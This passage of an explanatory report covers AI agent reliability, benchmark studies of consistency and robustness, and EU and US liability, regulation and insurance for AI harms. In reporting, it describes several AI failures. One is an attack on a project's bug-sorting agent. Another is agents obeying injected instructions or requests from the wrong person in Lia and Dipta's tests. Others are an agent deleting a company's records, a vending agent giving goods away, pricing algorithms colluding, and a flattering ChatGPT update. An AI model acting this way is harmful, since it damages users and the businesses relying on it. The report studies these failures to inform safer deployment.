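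OpenClaw is not itself malicious software, so the damage was probably small compared with what the attacker could have done. But the users had no contact with the bug-sorting agent, so they could not have protected themselves by being careful with their own prompts. A robustness test of Cline's coding features would not have found the weakness, because it was in a tool the makers used to run the project.

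### What makes failures less alike

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether several companies can train accurate models on one dataset without all of them failing the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails. Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values, and sometimes another run on the same data would get that person right. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases, if the learning method has a certain kind of stability, the chance that every run fails shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

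Repeating the training can't make up for missing data. Suppose one in 1,000 borrowers has an unusual but reliable source of income. A random sample of 1,000 borrowers has about a 37% chance of including nobody like this. All the lenders' models might then reject such people, however often they are retrained. With 5,000 borrowers, the chance falls to 0.7%, and about 2,300 more would cut it by another factor of ten. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can avoid this need for more data. The extra records also have to be new, so copying the old ones or buying the same dataset from another supplier doesn't help.

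Most companies that deploy AI can't choose their supplier's training data, but they can add protections outside the model, such as a refund limit, that don't share the model's learned faults.

Suppliers can also release a new model to one group of companies at a time, so that a serious fault reaches only the first group. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version running and the first companies report the faults they find. Releasing in stages also delays repairs, so a supplier fixing a security flaw that attackers are already using would do better to update everyone at once.

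## Whether more capable models are also more reliable

When a supplier releases a better model, every product built on it can improve at once. A shop that expects the next model to make far fewer mistakes might therefore see little point in spending months on test cases and refund limits. The shop would be right if the next model never made mistakes, because it would then answer correctly however customers worded their requests. Whether it makes sense to wait depends on how far models are from that point, and on whether they become more consistent as they become more capable.

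### Four parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether more capable models are also more reliable. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, running code or reading a spreadsheet. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

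Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also ran five rewordings of each task, written to imitate real users' typos and abbreviations. They changed data formats, such as how a tool writes dates, and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model searched the record for broken rules.

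| Dimension | What it covers | How the study measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | Variation across the five runs |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with new wording, new formats and tool faults | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
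| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks with a violation, and its severity |

The dimensions come from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. "Reliability" here has a broader meaning than in Leveson's definition, and "safety" has a narrower one that covers only rule-breaking during a task.

For outcome consistency, the study takes the average over all tasks of

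(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. Five passes out of five score 1. Four passes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Suppose two agents are each right 60% of the time. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks, it scores 1, and a company can learn which tasks to keep away from it. If the other passes every task in three runs out of five, it scores 0.04, and the company can't tell in advance which customers will get a wrong answer.

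The safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, with low severity counting as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent with 98% compliance and a harm score of 0.5 gets a high safety score of 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99, but at 1,000 requests a day, that could mean 20 medium violations. An agent that broke the rules in only 1% of tasks, but always with high severity, would also score 0.99, with ten severe violations a day. Because an average can hide rare but severe violations, Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and leave it out of their overall score.

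### Small gains in 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, possibly because an airline agent has a short list of permitted actions, while a search of the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used on GAIA also varied a lot. Many models were also sensitive to rewording, and several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when questions were rephrased without changing their meaning.

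The newer models did better on other measures. They broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its average success rate, also improved noticeably.

Good calibration alone doesn't help staff find an agent's mistakes. An agent that gets 70 of 100 tasks right and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which 30 answers are wrong. Agents' ability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures improved somewhat on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it. Even on the airline tasks, most agents were badly overconfident.

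Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the study's online dashboard, presents the gains in calibration and safety as evidence that deliberate optimisation works. In the paper, Rabanser and colleagues suspect the same but can't confirm it, because developers keep their training methods private. If they are right, these gains came from robustness work done by the supplier rather than the shop.

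### How far to trust the scores

The consistency formula scores a model that always fails a task as highly as one that always passes. If an old model fails a task in all five runs, it scores 1. If its successor passes four of the five, it scores only 0.36, though customers would prefer it. A model's consistency score can therefore fall when it starts to solve hard tasks. This may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem.

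The good results on tool faults also need a caveat. In the study's published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that a call ends in a lasting failure is then

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the experiments followed this code, the agent had to deal with a fault in only about 2% of calls, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that agents would cope when a payment company's service is failing often.

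Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. They used two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and did not test attacks. A language model judged the violations, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. The team switched off the deliberate randomness in models' answers where that was possible, so agents in real products may vary more.

They also answer the objection that enough capability would make reliability redundant. They agree that it would for a perfectly accurate model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep writing harder ones. Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. The point about harder tasks matters less to a shop that uses a model to handle refund requests, because new tests don't make those requests harder.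 If the shop's tasks stay the same, models could in time become nearly perfect at them.

### Right once and right every time

The best models are already close to reliable on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

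Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that four runs of each question in a group of four, 16 answers in total, would all be correct. This measure is strict, so a question that a model gets right in five of six runs scores one third, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the failure.

On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to answer a question correctly on all 16 tries, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did better because many of their errors fell on the same questions in every run. Across the 18 models, questions that a model always missed caused about half of the shortfall, and questions on which its answers varied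 caused the other half. A company that asks each question only once can find the first kind but may miss the second.

Unlike the Princeton study, this one gives no credit for consistent failure, and it shows rapid progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the strict measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%. Some older models did about as badly as Fable 5.1, but they can't be compared fairly with the newest because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of a panel of older models had sometimes failed. Both Fable models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on tests of programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, but it found no clear gain on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions.

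A deployer who lowers a model's reasoning effort to save money can lose much of this progress. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92% to 74% on the strict measure, below the 83% that the older GPT-6 Astra scored at high effort. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, so the results are more worrying for a shop that inspects photographs of returned shoes than for one whose agent only reads messages.

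The exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Volunteers working without tools answered 91% of a sample of the final questions correctly, but they attempted each question only once. The questions are also harder for models than everyday requests, because the researchers selected them to expose weaknesses.

### Better at the task, worse at repeating it

Longer tasks leave more room for variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of those every time. The model that can solve the most tasks may also not be the steadiest. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each of a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar software:

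| | Full marks at least once | Full marks in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 tasks | 9 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 tasks | 15 tasks |

A developer who can check several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right would do better with Astra. A leaderboard based on average scores would show both developers the same ranking, with Opus 5.5 slightly ahead.

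Real tasks also come with missing or misleading information. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, then removed a piece of information, added something irrelevant or made a detail wrong. The tasks remained solvable, but every model did worse. On average, the models lost 22% of their normal scores on one benchmark and 26% on the other. An outdated policy document, for example, could lead a shop's agent to approve refunds that the current rules forbid.

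The three most capable models lost less than half as much of their scores as the others on average. But with only ten models, the link between capability and robustness was too weak to rule out chance, and individual models varied widely from the trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on a general capability index, yet on one benchmark Pro lost 4% of its score and Flash lost 47%. Xu and colleagues read 30 of Flash's failures and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. They advise measuring robustness in the setting where the agent will work, because a general ranking predicts it poorly.

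A harsher test comes from Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They gave 16 models tasks in simulated apps and then added four everyday hazards:

- somebody other than the user asks the agent to change the task;
- text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated;
- a message invites the agent to make changes in an app that the task doesn't involve;
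- an action fails without any indication of whether it took effect.

With all four present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Lia and Dipta stress that the strongest models lost the most percentage points, but those models also started with the highest success rates. In relative terms, Fable 5.1's success rate fell by 42%, while the average fell by 55%. On these figures, capability helped, but Fable 5.1 still failed almost half the time when ordinary nuisances were present.

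The strongest models had the most trouble with requests from the wrong person. In one case, the user had chosen a new password for a payment app, and a friend emailed the agent to use a different one. This hazard alone made the stronger models fail 55% of the tasks they had otherwise passed. More attempts helped little. With all the hazards present, GPT-5.6 Sol's best result from four tries was 44%, compared with 93% on a single try without them. That looks more like a consistent mistake about whose instructions to follow than bad luck. An app could prevent it without a better model by asking the account holder to confirm any new password.

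### When nobody checks the work

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does on its own, the more reliable it has to be. In their example, an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to someone who reviews its work, as many programmers do with coding assistants, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a shop's staff cost $30 an hour and take ten minutes to decide a refund request, which comes to $5. Checking an agent's draft takes two minutes, or $1, and redoing a wrong one takes the full ten. Leaving aside the agent's own fee, the average cost per request is:

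| | 10% of decisions wrong | 2% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check every draft | $1.50 | $1.10 | $1.01 |
| Nobody checks, and an error costs $40 | $4.00 | $0.80 | $0.08 |
| Nobody checks, and an error costs $400 | $40.00 | $8.00 | $0.80 |

At 90% accuracy, the agent cuts the cost of a decision by 70% if staff check its drafts. Letting it act alone is cheaper than checking only when its error rate is below about 3% for $40 errors, or 0.25% for $400 errors. The first row assumes that staff catch every mistake, which is optimistic given the experiment in which most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Missed errors would weaken the case for checking and strengthen the case for making errors cheap to reverse.

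If the agent's failures were predictable, staff could check only the risky requests and let the rest through. For example, nearly all its mistakes might concern orders from abroad, or its confidence might drop whenever it was likely to be wrong. This is why it matters so much for unattended work that models have not improved on GAIA at telling good answers from bad ones.

People also tend to give more capable models longer tasks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and its tasks take 50 steps. The chance of at least one mistake in a task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about two in five. If the next model makes a mistake in only 0.1% of steps but its tasks take 500 steps, the chance is still about two in five. Better models can notice and repair some of their own mistakes, so the real failure rate may be lower. But if the owner lengthens tasks in proportion to each drop in the error rate, about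 the same share of tasks will fail, and each failure may do more damage because the agent takes more steps before anyone checks its work.

Some robustness work goes out of date. Instructions that stop one model from misreading foreign dates may be useless a few months later, so a shop that expects to change models soon has good reason not to spend much on them. But a daily limit on refunds works with any model, and the shop can raise it once a new model has a good record on the shop's own requests.

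## Who bears the losses: liability, regulation and insurance

A shop that uses AI to handle refunds has good reason to set a daily limit on them, because the limit protects its own money. It has less reason to pay for a check that catches wrongly refused refunds, because its customers bear that loss. How much robustness work a company does depends partly on how much of the damage it would have to pay for, and law and insurance can change that share.

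### The Hand rule

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

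B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists usually compare a precaution's cost with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose a company makes booking software with an AI agent, and each year there is a 4% chance that the agent will destroy records worth $500,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $8,000 a year would halve the chance, saving $10,000 a year on average. Society would gain a net $2,000 a year.

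But if the company's customers bear 70% of any loss, the safeguard saves the company only $3,000 a year. It would have to bear at least 80% of the loss to break even. A legal duty to compensate the customers changes the calculation:

| Legal rule | Company's yearly cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Loss left with customers if the company takes the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
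| No liability | $6,000 | $11,000 | $14,000 |
| Liable only if it skipped a worthwhile safeguard | $20,000 | $11,000 | $7,000 |
| Liable for every loss | $20,000 | $18,000 | None |

Both kinds of liability make the safeguard worth buying, but they leave different people with the losses that still occur.

In the table, every customer claims and wins. If some don't, the company buys the safeguard under the second rule only when customers recover more than about 36% of their losses, and under the third only when they recover more than about 71%. Hardly anyone will sue over a $40 refund, though businesses that have lost their records may well go to court.

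Applying the rule also requires knowing the probability of an accident. If the chance were 3% instead of 4%, the safeguard would cost more than it saved, and nobody has accident rates for AI agents precise enough to distinguish 3% from 4%. A court can apply the rule with more confidence when the precaution costs very little, such as a delay before a deletion takes effect.

Sometimes a company even gains from the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. A station owner who profits from such a fault has no financial reason to look for it.

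### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Its main requirement on robustness, Article 15, covers only high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, such as machinery, and systems intended for eight listed areas, including employment, education and credit assessment. A lender's software for judging applicants would normally count as high-risk, while a shop's refund agent or a video recommender normally would not.

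Article 15 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it for as long as the systems are in use. The article sets no numerical threshold for that level. The systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through measures such as backups and fail-safe plans.

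Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits AI agents better than the article's other measures do. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and there may be none when an agent has to share out limited housing assistance. But they argue that the Act treats robustness narrowly, as resilience to technical faults. For systems that keep learning, the Act deals mainly with biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. It mostly doesn't cover an agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or one that strays from its intended behaviour over weeks of dealing with customers. They acknowledge that the Act's wording about other people and systems leaves room for a broader reading.

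They are also concerned that the Act requires little of deployers. The only deployer duties they consider relevant to performance are monitoring the system and keeping logs, yet deployers often decide which tools and permissions an agent has. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent's permissions mattered more than the model's accuracy.

Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Selling snacks is not one of the Act's high-risk areas, so Article 15 would not apply to a commercial version of this agent.

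General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then tell that company about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, unless the provider had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses.

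The makers of the most capable general models have separate duties, which a voluntary code of practice spells out. The code requires them to always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These duties might prevent a catastrophe, but a maker could meet them with a model that often misreads returns policies.

Even the high-risk rules are not yet in force. The rules for the eight listed areas were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Authorities did begin enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, including new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

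### Losses the new liability directive covers

Product liability applies after harm has occurred, and it doesn't depend on whether a product is high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet, but it does not cover information, such as the contents of an e-book.

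Only people can claim, not companies, and only for three kinds of damage: death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Injury includes damage to mental health if it is medically recognised and certified. Here is how the directive would treat losses like those in earlier sections if they happened to people in the EU:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because companies can't claim and the data is for work |
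| An agent wipes family photographs from a home computer | Yes, unless the owner can recover them at no cost |
| A robot vacuum cleaner ruins a carpet at home | Yes |
| A chatbot's wrong answer costs a traveller $650 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An assistant shows a stranger somebody's address | No, because a breach of privacy is not enough alone |
| Software unfairly rejects a loan application | No, because neither discrimination nor lost money is enough alone |
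| A chatbot causes a depression that needs treatment | Yes, with medical certification |

In the "yes" cases, the victim must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In the "no" cases, the victim may have a claim under other laws, such as contract or data protection law. Air Canada's customer won compensation for a wrong answer without any special rule for AI.

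The directive covers data less generously than physical property. If a defective desk lamp sets fire to a laptop that a teacher uses both for personal purposes and for work, the teacher can claim compensation, because using property partly for work does not exclude it. But if an agent deletes an address book that the teacher uses for both purposes, the teacher cannot claim compensation under the directive. The European Parliament and Council excluded data with any professional use to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

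These limits exclude most of the best-documented losses from coding agents. PocketOS and the car-rental firms that used its software could not have claimed for their deleted records, even though the deletion did real damage. Who bears a business's losses depends mainly on its contracts with suppliers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses its AI agent causes. A large customer might negotiate better terms, but a firm with ten employees usually has to accept the standard ones.

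Under the directive, manufacturers can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, and countries can't cap that liability. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it. If a faulty model inside the product caused the damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either the seller or the model's maker.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which countries must adopt by 9 December 2026. In a post updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted theirs. Eight other countries had published bills, and the national versions were already starting to differ.

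### When an AI product is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test does not cover usefulness, so a recipe app is not defective merely because it is dull. A product is also not defective merely because a better version exists, such as a more reliable model that the same supplier releases a month later.

Several parts of the test concern robustness. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse such as lapses of concentration, as well as how the product interacts with other products and what it may learn after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe, so a line under the chat window saying the AI can make mistakes would not be a complete defence.

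A security weakness can also make a product defective. If it does, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal exploited the weakness. It can reduce its liability if the victim was negligent, for example by failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

Proving a defect in an AI system could be very expensive, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety requirements. If the technical complexity would still make proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The company can contest this.

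Companies also have a defence if they can show that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time would not have revealed the defect, whatever their own engineers knew. Countries may restrict this defence for some products. The defence is unlikely to work for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly for years. It is much less clear how courts will treat a rare input that a company could have found only with millions of tests.

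### Security duties for connected products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that connects to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI. It therefore covers many ordinary products, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with an app or a program installed on a laptop. It usually does not cover a service that runs entirely on a website, unless a connected product needs that service to work.

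The Act's first major duty for manufacturers, to report security problems, took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72.

The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable weaknesses, choose secure default settings, and provide security updates throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. For a home assistant that reads strangers' messages, this could require defences against hidden instructions. The Act doesn't require the assistant to give correct answers, and a vacuum cleaner that spreads a dog's mess across the carpet may still comply.

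### Chatbots in American courts

The United States has no equivalent of the new directive, so judges decide case by case whether a chatbot is a product. The leading early decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations.

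The distinction between design and content resembles the one the EU draws between software and information, and it may be just as hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, while a false statement about a returns policy looks more like content. But a lawyer could argue that the defect was the lack of a check on the statement.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old brought similar product claims over ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Both cases concern deaths, so they offer little guidance on smaller harms. Lawyers have less reason to take on a case worth a few hundred dollars unless they can combine thousands of claims.

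### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurance can make a company more or less careful. If the booking company's insurer charged $20,000 a year whatever precautions it took, the company would save nothing by buying the $8,000 safeguard. If the insurer charged $20,000 without the safeguard and $10,000 with it, the company would buy it. Such a discount requires that the company be liable for the whole loss and that the insurer know how well the safeguard works.

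Some insurers prefer not to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let an insurer remove claims connected with generative AI from a business's general liability policy. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

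Shared models are one reason insurers are cautious. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 20 claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely see more than 30. But if all the companies use the same model and a fault in it causes that loss at every one, the insurer owes $500 million. An insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how many customers it covers for each model, provided it knows which models they use.

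Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform poorly. Armilla first assesses the tool, and the policy pays if performance later falls below the assessed level. This gives a company a reason to have its product tested and to watch for distribution shift. The policy is less useful against errors the tool was already making when it was assessed. If a chatbot was wrong 5% of the time then and still is, its performance has not fallen, so the policy does not pay.

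Insurers can choose whether to add AI exclusions, and an older policy may cover an AI error without mentioning AI, so the existence of exclusions doesn't show how many businesses lack cover. A small firm would need to ask its insurer whether its policy covers an AI agent deleting a customer's records.

### How many large companies acknowledge the risk

Liability and insurance prices influence a company only if somebody there recognises the risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies publicly acknowledge no AI risk (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). They studied 539 documents, including an annual report from every company in their study.

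Their estimate of 3.6% for lack of capability or robustness has an interval of 2.0% to 8.1%. It combines the 18 mentions among the 100 largest companies with a random sample of 100 from the other 900. Each sampled company stands for nine, so the estimate implies that just two of them mentioned the risk:

18 + 2 × 9 = 36 companies out of 1,000

One more mention in the sample would have raised the figure to 4.5%, so the exact number is uncertain, but acknowledgement is clearly rare among companies outside the top 100. The estimate for security weaknesses in AI systems is 2.4%.

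A company's failure to mention a risk is weak evidence that it is unaware of the risk, and companies that do mention a risk may still do nothing about it. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues emailed companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied. The sample also excludes unlisted companies, including most small firms that use AI agents.

What companies choose to mention may still matter. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect those whose costs fall on other people. The Hand calculation would predict this for a company that bears 30% of a loss. They also cite evidence that compulsory reporting can change behaviour. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European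 companies. Emissions are easier to measure than the robustness of a chatbot, so a reporting rule for AI might lengthen companies' reports but change their behaviour less.

### The case against wider duties

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made negligence claims under national law easier to prove. Because some countries allow such claims for purely financial loss, it could have helped some of the people the product directive leaves out.

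Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring it back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules, some of which have yet to take effect.

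Kokalari's point about timing is reasonable. The product directive is only now starting to apply, and the high-risk rules are at least a year away. A new law written before courts have applied these rules could duplicate them. But waiting won't close every gap, because the directive excludes purely financial losses and data used for work.

Compliance costs are a more general objection. Suppose a law requires a yearly outside assessment that costs $40,000. That is 8% of revenue for a firm with sales of $500,000, and 0.008% for one with sales of $500 million. If the small firm's product causes $5,000 of harm a year, the assessment costs eight times as much as the harm it could prevent. The requirement then fails the Hand test, and it could push small competitors out of the market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave New York's city council a similar warning when it asked the council to impose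 duties only on high-risk uses.

A threshold based on the number of users or the size of possible losses would spare most small firms. But a small firm's agent can destroy records worth far more than the firm. If the booking company has assets of only $100,000, it can't pay for a $500,000 loss, so even with full legal liability, the $8,000 safeguard saves it just $2,000 a year. Compulsory insurance would protect its customers, but only if an insurer were willing to sell it a policy.

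Slower releases can do harm as well. Suppose a new version of a refund agent would save customers $30,000 a month in wrongly refused refunds. A three-month review would cost them $90,000, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents larger losses. Regulators could let urgent repairs through more quickly, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a repair, and an update meant as an improvement can make a product worse. For example, OpenAI meant to improve ChatGPT with the update that made it flatter people.

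These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe the same procedure for everyone. Liability lets a company choose its own precautions, and a shop with a $30,000 daily refund limit may need few other precautions. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

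Many losses from ordinary AI products are too small for any one customer to sue over. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses thousands of $40 refunds a year, a consumer regulator could order the shop to repay all of the customers. The shop would then have a reason to find the fault, and the regulator would not have to tell it how to build the agent.
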